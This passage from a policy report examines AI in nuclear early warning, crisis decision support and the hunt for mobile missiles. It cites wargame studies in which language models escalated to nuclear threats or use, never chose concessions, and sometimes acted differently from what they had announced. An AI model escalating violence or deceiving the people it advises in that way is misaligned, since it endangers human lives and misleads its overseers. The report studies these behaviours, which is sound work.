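| One sensor, in a crisis | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1,000 | 1 | Over 99% |
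| Two sensors read by one model, which fails on both together 1 time in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | About 1,000 | 50% |

Better detection hardly changes how often an alarm is real. If the first system caught only 99 per cent of attacks, its alarms would still be real about 9 per cent of the time, so a claim that software detects nearly every launch is of little help to a leader deciding whether to believe an alarm. Cutting false alarms tenfold, which would be a remarkable achievement for an AI program, would make one sensor's alarms real about half the time. Adding a second independent sensor would raise that share far more.

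However, a state cannot always count on having two independent sensors. In November 1979 four command centres seemed to confirm one another, but they were all showing output from the same NORAD computers. An enemy strike on a radar, even with conventional weapons (discussed in a later section), would leave a state with one sensor just as war had become more likely. A leader would be right to take an alarm more seriously then, but in the example half of the alarms would still be false.

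The real record looks worse than the example, at least at the lowest level of alarm. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences, roughly two a week, on detections that might have threatened North America. None of the detections was an attack, and only four of the conferences went up to the next level. None reached the level that brings in the president. The low threshold was deliberate. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to miss nothing, which meant officers had to rule out many detections.

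### What AI could and could not fix

The main argument for using AI in early warning is that it could give leaders more time. Faster missiles leave them less, and Horowitz suggests that software able to recognise a launch sooner could recover some of it, so that a leader under pressure could think slowly instead of reacting. Another argument is that people get tired and make mistakes. But in the Chinese system, faster processing could save at most the two minutes or so between a satellite's detection and the alert, and software cannot help a radar detect a missile that has not yet climbed into its view. Two extra minutes would still matter to someone who has between three and seven, provided that commanders did not use them to launch sooner.

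The second argument is that AI could make warnings more accurate. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, and is meant to reduce false tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor from its odd readings. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Some Chinese scholars are hopeful too. Saalman cites a 2022 paper by an academic at Dalian Maritime University, which argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement.

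These tools would have helped in some of the historical cases more than in others. Software trained on enough pictures of sunlit cloud might have prevented Petrov's false alarm, and software trained to recognize falling rocket bodies might have prevented the one from the Oregon radar. A program that checks for strange data might have spotted the random twos of June 1980, though an ordinary software fix written for exactly that fault did not. The March 1980 alarm is a harder case because the missiles were real and the uncertainty was about what the Soviet Union intended. Agahi thinks AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether one is a threat. Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm depended on such context, because it concerned how Americans would start a war.

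The false alarm of November 1979, when NORAD's screens showed a simulated mass attack, is the hardest case for AI. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train attack-warning algorithms on simulated data, because there is no large collection of nuclear attacks to learn from. A model trained on such simulations might well have classified the 1979 one as an attack, and with high confidence. Data on single launches is less scarce. Hart and Goldwater describe satellites comparing each heat signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles, and states still test missiles regularly.

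Testing these systems without simulation is also hard. If a system makes no mistakes in n trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that a program raises a false alarm less than once in 100,000 occasions would therefore take about 300,000 trials without an error. American officers held about 3,850 warning conferences, most of them routine, in the 18 months to June 1980. At that pace, collecting 300,000 real cases would take more than a century.

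Horowitz lists two further dangers. An enemy or a third party might hack the software or feed it false signals. A government that trusted the software might also employ fewer watch officers, or keep them but find that they no longer questioned it (the next section covers experiments on this tendency, called automation bias). He doubts that armed forces would automate warning completely. They test their systems strictly, and they can train operators to question the software. He thinks a state that fears losing its leadership to a first strike is the most likely to consider full automation, but that it is improbable even there.

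Even without full automation, the problem in the last row of the table remains. A program that merges satellite and radar data gives the leader one clear picture but also gives both sensors a common point of failure. In June 1980 officers recognized the false alarm because they could check the sensors separately from the processed display. If AI is to make warning more reliable, officers will need to keep that ability, with the raw feeds on separate screens and perhaps a separate model for each sensor, built by different teams from different data. A filter that dismisses alarms too readily is also dangerous, because an attacker could try to make a real strike look like a false alarm. In 1980 Brown was already worried that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one.

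### China's new warning system

China is the state whose warning system is changing fastest. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), published that December, concludes that China probably made progress in 2024 towards what it calls an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which it describes as similar to launch on warning. Its evidence is that China:

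- put two more satellites, probably with infrared sensors, into high orbit in 2024 and early 2025;
- runs several large radars that can detect ballistic missiles thousands of kilometres away;
- launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre in December 2024, as such a counterstrike would require;
- has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with solid-fuel missiles.

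The Pentagon expects China to keep refining the system and training with it for the rest of the decade. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that such a system would work much like the American and Russian ones. His team, which monitors the silo fields on commercial satellite images, has not found enough evidence to corroborate the Pentagon's figure of 100 loaded silos, though he says the Pentagon may have other intelligence. China's white paper of November 2025 lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities the country is building, according to Saalman.

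All this points towards the ability to launch on warning, but it does not show that China has adopted that posture. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China has deployed no more than 34 warheads, so if more than 100 silos do hold missiles, most of those missiles have no warhead and could not be used to retaliate within minutes. China could still fit the warheads during a crisis, when an alarm would be more believable and a false alarm more dangerous.

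The Pentagon's account of China's warning system does not mention AI, so Saalman's expectation that the system will use it remains unconfirmed. Nobody outside China knows how often the new satellites raise false alarms, and the system's operators may not know yet either, because it is still under development.

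## What does AI advice do to human judgement in a nuclear crisis?

For most of a nuclear crisis, no missiles are in the air, and leaders are trying to work out what the other side intends, how it would react to a strike or a concession, and how long they can safely wait. Armed forces are adopting software to help with these questions, and its advice could sway leaders even if they keep the final decision. Experiments suggest that some people rely too much on machine advice, and that language models (programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of it) propose nuclear threats fairly readily. But these experiments studied people and models separately, whereas a real crisis would combine them.

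### Describing, predicting and recommending

Chernavskikh and Palayer note in their SIPRI paper that a single decision-support system may describe, predict and recommend, and that each function can mislead a leader in a different way.

A descriptive system sorts reports, images and radar tracks into a summary that a commander can take in, but the commander cannot see what the summary leaves out. Suppose twelve of a rival's missile launchers leave their garrison and the software labels them "dispersing for combat". They might be going to a yearly exercise, but the label excludes that possibility. Layout and phrasing can influence a leader in the same way. Chernavskikh and Palayer add that people may overrate a system simply because they can talk to it in ordinary language.

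A predictive system looks for patterns in past data and projects them forward. This works well where physics governs the outcome, as with the impact point of a ballistic missile, but less well for predicting what a government will do. The software has to infer intentions from actions, and a government may be hiding its intentions or may not have made up its mind.

A prescriptive AI system recommends courses of action. A leader who has six minutes to decide and a ranked list of four options will probably pick one of the four, even if the best move is a phone call that isn't on the list. The most advanced models are also opaque, so the leader cannot tell whether the top option reflects a sound reading of the rival or a quirk of the training data. Chernavskikh and Palayer worry that opaque recommendations bias leaders towards acting.

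### Odds and intentions

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in the journal *International Security* in 2021/22 that AI makes people more important in war, because prediction does not replace judgement. Chernavskikh and Palayer make the same point by distinguishing puzzles from mysteries. How many launchers have left the garrison is a puzzle that more data will solve, but whether the rival would rather fight than back down is a mystery, and even the rival's own leaders may not know the answer.

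Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, proposes that the Pentagon build models of Chinese decision-making that include profiles of individual leaders. He imagines one of these models assessing an American conventional strike on a naval base on Hainan island. In his made-up figures, there is a 68 per cent chance that China replies with conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance that it does nothing, a 10 per cent chance that it destroys the Guam base with a nuclear weapon, and a 2 per cent chance that it strikes Hawaii with one.

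A president who believed these odds would see a 12 per cent chance of a nuclear reply. Whether a naval base is worth that risk depends on what the president values, and more data would not settle it. Nobody could check the odds either, because the United States and China have not fought each other since China acquired nuclear weapons. Weather forecasters can compare a 10 per cent chance of rain with what happened on hundreds of past days, but no such record exists to show whether the 2 per cent should have been 20.

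Peters wants humans to keep the decision and treat the model as one input among several. He concludes that if AI can predict an adversary's response better than people can, not using it is irresponsible. His argument depends on that condition, but there is no track record for comparing AI and human predictions of how adversaries respond in a nuclear crisis.

### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

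Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can lead people to fail to act because the machine raised no alert, or to act on an alert that was wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable.

Both too much and too little trust in automated systems have cost lives. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification of the American Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. The crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026),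 in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

Some invented numbers show why accepting everything can be sensible in one job and dangerous in another. Suppose a program that identifies targets is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases:

- An operator who accepts every output makes 5 mistakes.
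- An operator who checks each case, catches 3 of the errors and wrongly overrules 2 correct outputs makes 4 mistakes.
- An operator who distrusts the program, catches the same 3 errors and overrules 10 correct outputs makes 12 mistakes.

Accepting all of an AI's advice when spotting trucks is almost as good as checking it carefully, and much faster. The same approach is not good enough for a nuclear alarm, because any one of the 5 mistakes could start a war.

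Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to AI advice by surveying 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. Each participant tried to identify an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected how people responded.

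Horowitz and Kahn say they studied the general public because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, so their results do not carry over directly to presidents. But few heads of government are AI specialists. If the pattern holds for them too, a leader who has used a chatbot and sat through a briefing may be more at risk than one who has never used AI.

Kahn and colleagues then ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's, although the researchers had reasons to expect soldiers to do worse, since modern war rewards speed and most officers know little about how AI works. Kahn and colleagues think military education and lessons on AI may explain the result, but say they can't prove it. The cadets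 were also volunteers, from 529 invited, at an academy whose theme that year was "The Human and the Machine", and they were answering a 12-minute survey for a small course credit. The result is encouraging evidence about training, but weak evidence about how officers would use AI advice in a real command post.

Reliable software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A nuclear decision aid would probably perform well in repeated exercises, so its users would have learned to trust it before its first real crisis, for which it would have had no real training examples.

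It is harder to establish how soldiers use such systems in war. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* cites a press account of operators of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, approving its conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." But the essay allows that the software may simply have made these operators better at targeting. Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets from a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept.

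### Threats that a machine would carry out

Automation can also affect whether an opponent believes a nuclear threat. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited stake is hard to believe because the leader might back down when the time came. A system that would launch by itself removes that possibility. In 2025, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in survey experiments with British members of parliament and members of the public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia. They found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible than ordinary ones because they reduced human control.

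Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, calls this finding troubling for crisis stability. It gives a state a motive to automate, or to pretend that it has, even if its leaders know that a false alarm could then start a war. By some accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system came close to this kind of automation. But survey respondents are told that the automated system exists, while a real government would have to wonder whether it was a bluff, and might attack the command links before the system could act. The experiment measures how believable a threat sounds, and provides much less evidence about whether it would work.

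### Language models in the leader's chair

In 2024, two groups of researchers tested language models in wargames. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries and found that most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably. In rare cases, the resulting arms races ended in nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same US–China crisis, with no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario. Chernavskikh and Palayer credit the human comparison to Rivera's group, but two later papers credit it to Lamparth's. Both studies used models of GPT-4's generation or older, which are long out of date, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

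Payne, of King's College London, tested newer models in a longer game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on the Cold War. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words. The program had a small chance of replacing a choice with a more violent one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

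| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Games at or above tactical nuclear use | Games at or above a strategic nuclear threat | Games that reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7%, by choice |

The win counts exclude games in which a model played itself. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of using tactical nuclear weapons (smaller weapons meant for the battlefield). No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

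Peters cites this result as AI using nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated conflicts, which may overstate it. Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic strikes above tactical nuclear use, so a game that went straight from conventional fighting to that threat would count as having passed the tactical level, even if no nuclear weapon had been used. In one game, Claude described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

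Deadlines had the most striking effect. GPT-5.2 escalated past the tactical level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suspects that training to avoid harmful answers raises the threshold for escalation but doesn't keep it fixed, though he can't prove this from outside the company. He also concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. Still, real crises have deadlines, and testing GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have made it look very restrained.

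The games also show why predicting intentions is difficult. In one, Claude held a commanding lead on turn 11 of 12, and its assessment treated GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then issued a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another, Gemini's output included the possibility that its opponent's habit of bluffing might hide a real strike, but still predicted restraint. Both forecasts were reasonable given the opponents' earlier behaviour, but that behaviour came from turns when the opponents still had time to spare.

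*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test so far. It is a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising and how alarming the wording was. Eight models answered each version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

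In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. The combined share of nuclear threats and nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, and nearly all of these were threats.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the contrast with Payne's results needs explaining. Part of it arises because Payne's models had many turns in which to choose nuclear use. A model that did so on 2 per cent of turns would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28 per cent of games lasting 16 turns, the average length of Payne's games. The rest probably comes from the design of the studies. Payne's models faced an opponent that kept hitting back in a contest that one side had to win, and some of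 their instructions warned that the opportunity might not come again. Jensen and colleagues asked only single questions. In a real crisis opponents hit back, but there are also allies, back channels and the option of asking for more information, and neither test offered much of that.

The models' inconsistency may be the most worrying result for decision support. When asked the same question five times, with only the order of the options shuffled, the models gave the same answer every time for just 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Two staff officers could put the same question to the same model, and only one of them would then brief the president on a nuclear threat. More consistent models were not necessarily more restrained, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers of the eight and also chose nuclear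 use most often.

The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. On average they chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. But a model that exaggerates North Korean aggression would mislead an American analyst who asked it to play Kim Jong Un's government, as Peters proposes planners do for China. The analyst would report a more dangerous enemy than the real one, and nothing in the model's answer would reveal the exaggeration.

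Neither study included human players, so neither shows whether the models are more or less warlike than people facing the same choices. Jensen and colleagues used only English, and they report that another researcher found some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when asked to reason in Japanese. Developers have since replaced most of the models. A defence ministry's system would have its own instructions and documents, and might behave differently. Above all, the models were playing leaders in games where nobody could die. Payne says that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The games can show the sort of advice a model might feed into a briefing, and how much that advice changes with a deadline, a country's name or a second attempt.

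### Fabricated video and audio

AI-generated fakes from outside the command system can also mislead a leader. Cheap software can now produce a fake video of a president announcing mobilisation, or a fake phone call in a general's voice. In March 2022, about three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian television channel's website that showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. The video was crude, and Zelensky denied it the same day.

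A fake does not have to be sophisticated to reach a minister. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter to an invented news story in which Israel threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. He reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, though nothing came of it.

A fake video would be unlikely to set off a launch by itself, because satellites and radars would still show no missiles. Earlier in a crisis, though, it could persuade a government to raise its alert level or disperse its launchers, and the other side would then detect those moves and have to interpret them. The video could also enter decision-support systems, which draw on open-source material as well as secret sensors. A system might summarise it as one more report of mobilisation, and people reading the summary would not see the grainy picture that would have made them suspicious.

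Dismissing a real recording as fake may be just as dangerous as believing a fake one. Once leaders know that any recording could be fake, they have an excuse to disbelieve a real one, including a rival's televised promise not to attack. A direct call between the two governments would often settle whether the recording was real, provided that each side trusted the voice on the line. No synthetic recording is publicly known to have changed a state's nuclear alert level, so this danger remains theoretical.

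### What people get wrong without AI

None of this would count against AI advice if tired and frightened people did worse without it. New Paradigms Forum argues that AI support for nuclear decisions should be judged against the help leaders have now. For an American president, that may be a few minutes on the phone with frightened advisers who have just woken up. Petrov's calm is famous because the story ended well, but the crew of the *Vincennes* also trusted their own judgement over the machine's, and they were wrong.

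A well-designed AI system might help most by slowing people down. Horowitz, drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, argues that people under time pressure fall back on quick, intuitive judgement. Software that processes every incoming report could flag evidence that doesn't fit, such as a rival's bombers still parked in the open when it seems to be preparing a first strike. But if the same software lets conventional forces fight faster, leaders may fear losing before they have had time to think. Horowitz warns that this could push them towards launch on warning or towards giving subordinates advance authority to launch.

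He expects the danger to be greatest in a system's first years of service. New technologies tend to go through a period of hype, when users overrate the system and stop looking for errors. Later they may trust it less than it deserves. On this view, training that exposes operators to the system's failures could shorten the risky period. Chernavskikh and Palayer also want operators to check the system's output against separate sources, but a leader facing a launch-on-warning decision might have no time for that.

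The case for using AI is stronger in the months before a crisis. A model that is unreliable at estimating probabilities may still be good at identifying possibilities. If American planners simulated a raid on China's DF-26 launchers a hundred times, Beijing might treat it as an attack on its nuclear force in several of the runs, and the planners could then account for a danger they had overlooked. Payne similarly argues for simulation because it can run thousands of crises that nobody could stage with human players, though he says the models first need calibrating against how people reason.

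Inconsistent answers would do little harm in this kind of work and might even help, since each run could turn up a path the others missed. It would be harmful, though, to treat the share of runs that included nuclear retaliation as the probability of nuclear war, for example by telling the president that the chance was 3 per cent because retaliation occurred in 3 of the 100 runs.

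## Can AI help find and destroy mobile missiles?

AI can help an attacker find and destroy mobile missile launchers, mainly by shortening the time between a sensor detecting a vehicle and a weapon reaching it. This helps wear down a conventional missile force, as the United States and Israel tried to do in Iran in 2026. Disarming a nuclear-armed state is much harder, because a single surviving launcher could destroy a city. After nearly 40 days of bombing, Iran still had about half its launchers by most estimates outside Israel, although some of them lay under rubble.

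A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile, and it survives by moving and hiding. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea all have nuclear missiles on such vehicles.

### From detection to confirmation

Public debate usually breaks an attack on a launcher into five steps, and AI does not help equally with all of them.

1. Detect: a satellite, drone, aircraft or ground sensor picks up something that might be a launcher. Armed forces collect far more imagery than their analysts can look at, so software that scans all of it saves a lot of time.
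2. Identify: someone decides whether the object is a launcher, a lorry or a decoy. AI speeds this up too, but its errors multiply. If a region has 100,000 lorries and 20 launchers, software that wrongly flags one lorry in 1,000 will produce about 100 false targets.
3. Track: sensors follow the vehicle until a weapon arrives. Software can hand it over from one sensor to the next and guess its route, but it can't fill a long gap in coverage.
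4. Strike: a commander assigns a weapon, which then has to get there. AI can shorten the assignment and help the weapon home in at the end, but has little effect on the flight time.
5. Confirm: someone checks whether the strike worked. Software can compare images from before and after, but a burnt-out decoy may look like a burnt-out launcher, and a picture of a collapsed tunnel doesn't show what is inside.

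Horowitz writes that drones can watch an area for long periods, and that algorithms might merge data from many sensors fast enough to follow launchers almost in real time. But to disarm a state, an attacker has to track all its launchers at once, perhaps across a very large country, and pass their positions to the strike forces. By the time the weapons arrive, the launchers will have moved. Horowitz thinks so much could go wrong, especially against an enemy trying to hide, that an attacker would probably hesitate.

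### How far a launcher can get

A launcher driving at 50 km/h covers 8.3 km in 10 minutes, so 10 minutes after its last sighting it could be anywhere in a circle of about 218 square kilometres. After 3 minutes the circle is only about 20 square kilometres. Saving a few minutes matters so much because the area grows with the square of the delay.

If a nuclear warhead wrecks any launcher within 3 km (an invented figure), it covers 28 square kilometres. One warhead is enough if it lands 3 minutes after the launcher was last seen, but after 10 minutes the attacker needs at least eight. With conventional bombs that work within 100 metres, the attacker would need more than 600 to cover the area the launcher could have reached in 3 minutes, and about 7,000 to cover the area it could have reached in 10. An attacker with conventional weapons therefore has to know where the launcher is when the weapon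 lands.

The circle overstates the search area, because heavy vehicles need roads. After 10 minutes, a launcher that stays on one road is somewhere along a 17 km stretch of it, though it may already be hidden in a tunnel or a wood.

AI helps most when the attacker already has aircraft or drones overhead, because their weapons take less time to reach the target. Suppose analysis and orders take 7 minutes, and an armed drone circling nearby needs another 3 to hit the target. Software that eliminated the 7 minutes would shrink the search area from 218 square kilometres to 20. For a missile with a 30-minute flight, the same saving would shrink the area only from about 2,990 square kilometres to 1,960, which would still take about 70 of the hypothetical warheads to cover. The missile could receive new coordinates in flight, but only if the sensors never lost the launcher and the defender failed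 to jam the link.

### Lieber and Press, and the replies

*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, makes the best-known argument that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. Lieber and Press argue that states have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them or having many of them, and that technology and arms cuts have weakened all three methods. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* is a short version of their argument.

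Lieber and Press are more tentative about mobile missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. Since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster. Lieber and Press treat AI as one of several technologies that add to the effect of better sensors. They accept that finding mobile forces remains a major challenge, and that states can still build forces that would survive an attack. But they say hiding is getting harder, and that weaker states will suffer most. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid further cuts to its arsenal, partly because smaller arsenals give an attacker fewer targets to destroy.

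Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, dispute the claim about American missile submarines, which the next section discusses. The most direct test of the claim about mobile launchers is MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Hide and Seek*. MacDonald simulated groups of radar satellites, worked out how often each group would detect launchers, and calculated how many weapons an attacker would need to cover the remaining uncertainty about their locations. Tracking launchers this way took 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. The defender could also disrupt the tracking with countermeasures that were cheap or already available. MacDonald concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles vulnerable enough to upset strategic stability.

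That result covers radar satellites alone. An attacker that also has drones over the launchers' roads, or an informant in the missile force, may need less satellite coverage. Satellites may also become cheaper, though the countermeasures would still work. *The end of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) introduces a broader set of papers on small satellites, machine learning, cyber weapons and quantum technologies. It says that, overall, the papers suggest American prospects for "damage limitation" are "poor and declining". Damage limitation means destroying enough of an enemy's nuclear weapons to make its retaliation bearable.

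The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Glaser's project is about major powers disarming one another, whereas Lieber and Press are most worried about weaker states, so the United States could be unable to disarm Russia while North Korea is in growing danger. But Lieber and Press think searching is improving faster than hiding, and Glaser expects the reverse, at least between major powers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve in response to each other, so it is risky to project the progress of either one alone. For example, a launcher's owner can use the same image-recognition software that finds launchers to check which camouflage works.

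### Destroying every launcher

An attack that destroys nearly all of a nuclear force can still fail. If an attacker has probability p of destroying each launcher, and the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all n launchers is pⁿ. With p at 95 per cent, the chance of destroying every launcher is 36 per cent for a force of 20 but only 0.6 per cent for a force of 100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | All 10 destroyed | All 20 destroyed | All 50 destroyed | All 100 destroyed |
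|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 1% | Under 0.01% | Practically never |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

On these figures, small forces are the most exposed. If AI raised an attacker's success rate from 80 to 95 per cent, a state with 100 launchers could still be almost certain that some would survive. For a state with 20, the chance of losing all of them would rise from about 1 in 100 to more than 1 in 3. Even then, the attacker would face a 64 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation, and few leaders would accept that risk unless they thought the other side was about to fire anyway. Missile defences might reduce the risk if they could shoot down the one or two missiles left, as a later section explains.

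How well a nuclear force would survive a surprise attack depends on how many separate places hold a weapon that could be fired, so launcher counts can make a force look safer than it is. India has 88 land-based launchers and Pakistan has 126, but most or all of their warheads are in storage. A surprise attacker would aim at the storage sites, which are probably fewer than the launchers and don't move. In a crisis, a state can increase the number of places an attacker must hit by fitting warheads and sending the launchers out.

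### Why the launchers' fates are linked

The calculation assumes that the chance of success against each launcher is independent of the others, which is doubtful. Launchers of the same type share a shape, camouflage and drills. If the attacker has broken into the radio network that directs them, it may find them all. If it relies on one image-recognition program, a decoy that fools the program in one place may fool it everywhere. The first explosions would also warn the remaining crews.

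In an extreme case, the attacker's system works perfectly 95 per cent of the time and fails completely the other 5 per cent. Each launcher still has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, and on average 5 out of 100 survive. But the chance of destroying all 100 is now 95 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent if each launcher's fate were independent, and there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 survive. Real systems fall somewhere between these two cases, and neither side can measure where.

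The 0.6 per cent figure therefore does not prove that large mobile forces are safe, because a weakness shared by all the missiles could expose them together. The attacker has no more reason to be confident, since a failure could leave it facing the whole force. AI may make such linked failures more common, because the same software would assess every image.

### The campaign against Iran

Iran has no nuclear weapons, but it relies on ballistic missiles for deterrence and fires many of them from vehicles. Israel attacked these launchers in June 2025. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. The Insider gives the Israeli estimate as 50 to 60 per cent of a force of 200 to 250. Both versions imply roughly 120 launchers destroyed, so they differ mostly on how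 many Iran had before the attacks. Visual evidence confirmed the loss of fewer than 100 Iranian weapons systems and vehicles of all kinds.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and early claims about the number of missile launchers destroyed were large. *Half of Iran's missile launchers destroyed in first 24 hours* (Jewish News, 2026) cites a military official's claim that 200 were destroyed on the first day. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile specialist at the University of Oslo's nuclear project, reported for the Center for European Policy Analysis that within about a week the Israeli Air Force was claiming more than 300. On 11 March, Israel's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said about two-thirds of the launchers were gone, according to *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (Vilches Arguello, 2026).

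Progress then seems to have slowed. The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, said the number of launchers had barely changed after a week of intensive bombing. Israel put the share of launchers "disabled" by the sixteenth day at 70 per cent, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

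By early April, the United States and Israel were giving different figures for Iran's surviving launchers. Israel Hayom's *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (2026) reported that the American assessment counted about half the launchers as intact, including some that strikes had buried. Israel excluded the buried ones and put the usable share at 20 to 25 per cent. A slightly earlier Israeli assessment, relayed by This Is Beirut's *Iran Retains Significant Missile Capabilities Despite Strikes*, put the losses at about 200 launchers destroyed and another 80 trapped behind blocked tunnel entrances. If Iran started with about 400, as the first-day claim implies, half were destroyed and 70 per cent were either destroyed or trapped. The allies may have been counting much the same evidence differently.

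However, the later total of 200 destroyed is the same as the claim for the first day alone, and lower than the 300 claimed a week into the war. Either some early claims were too high, or the categories changed, or both.

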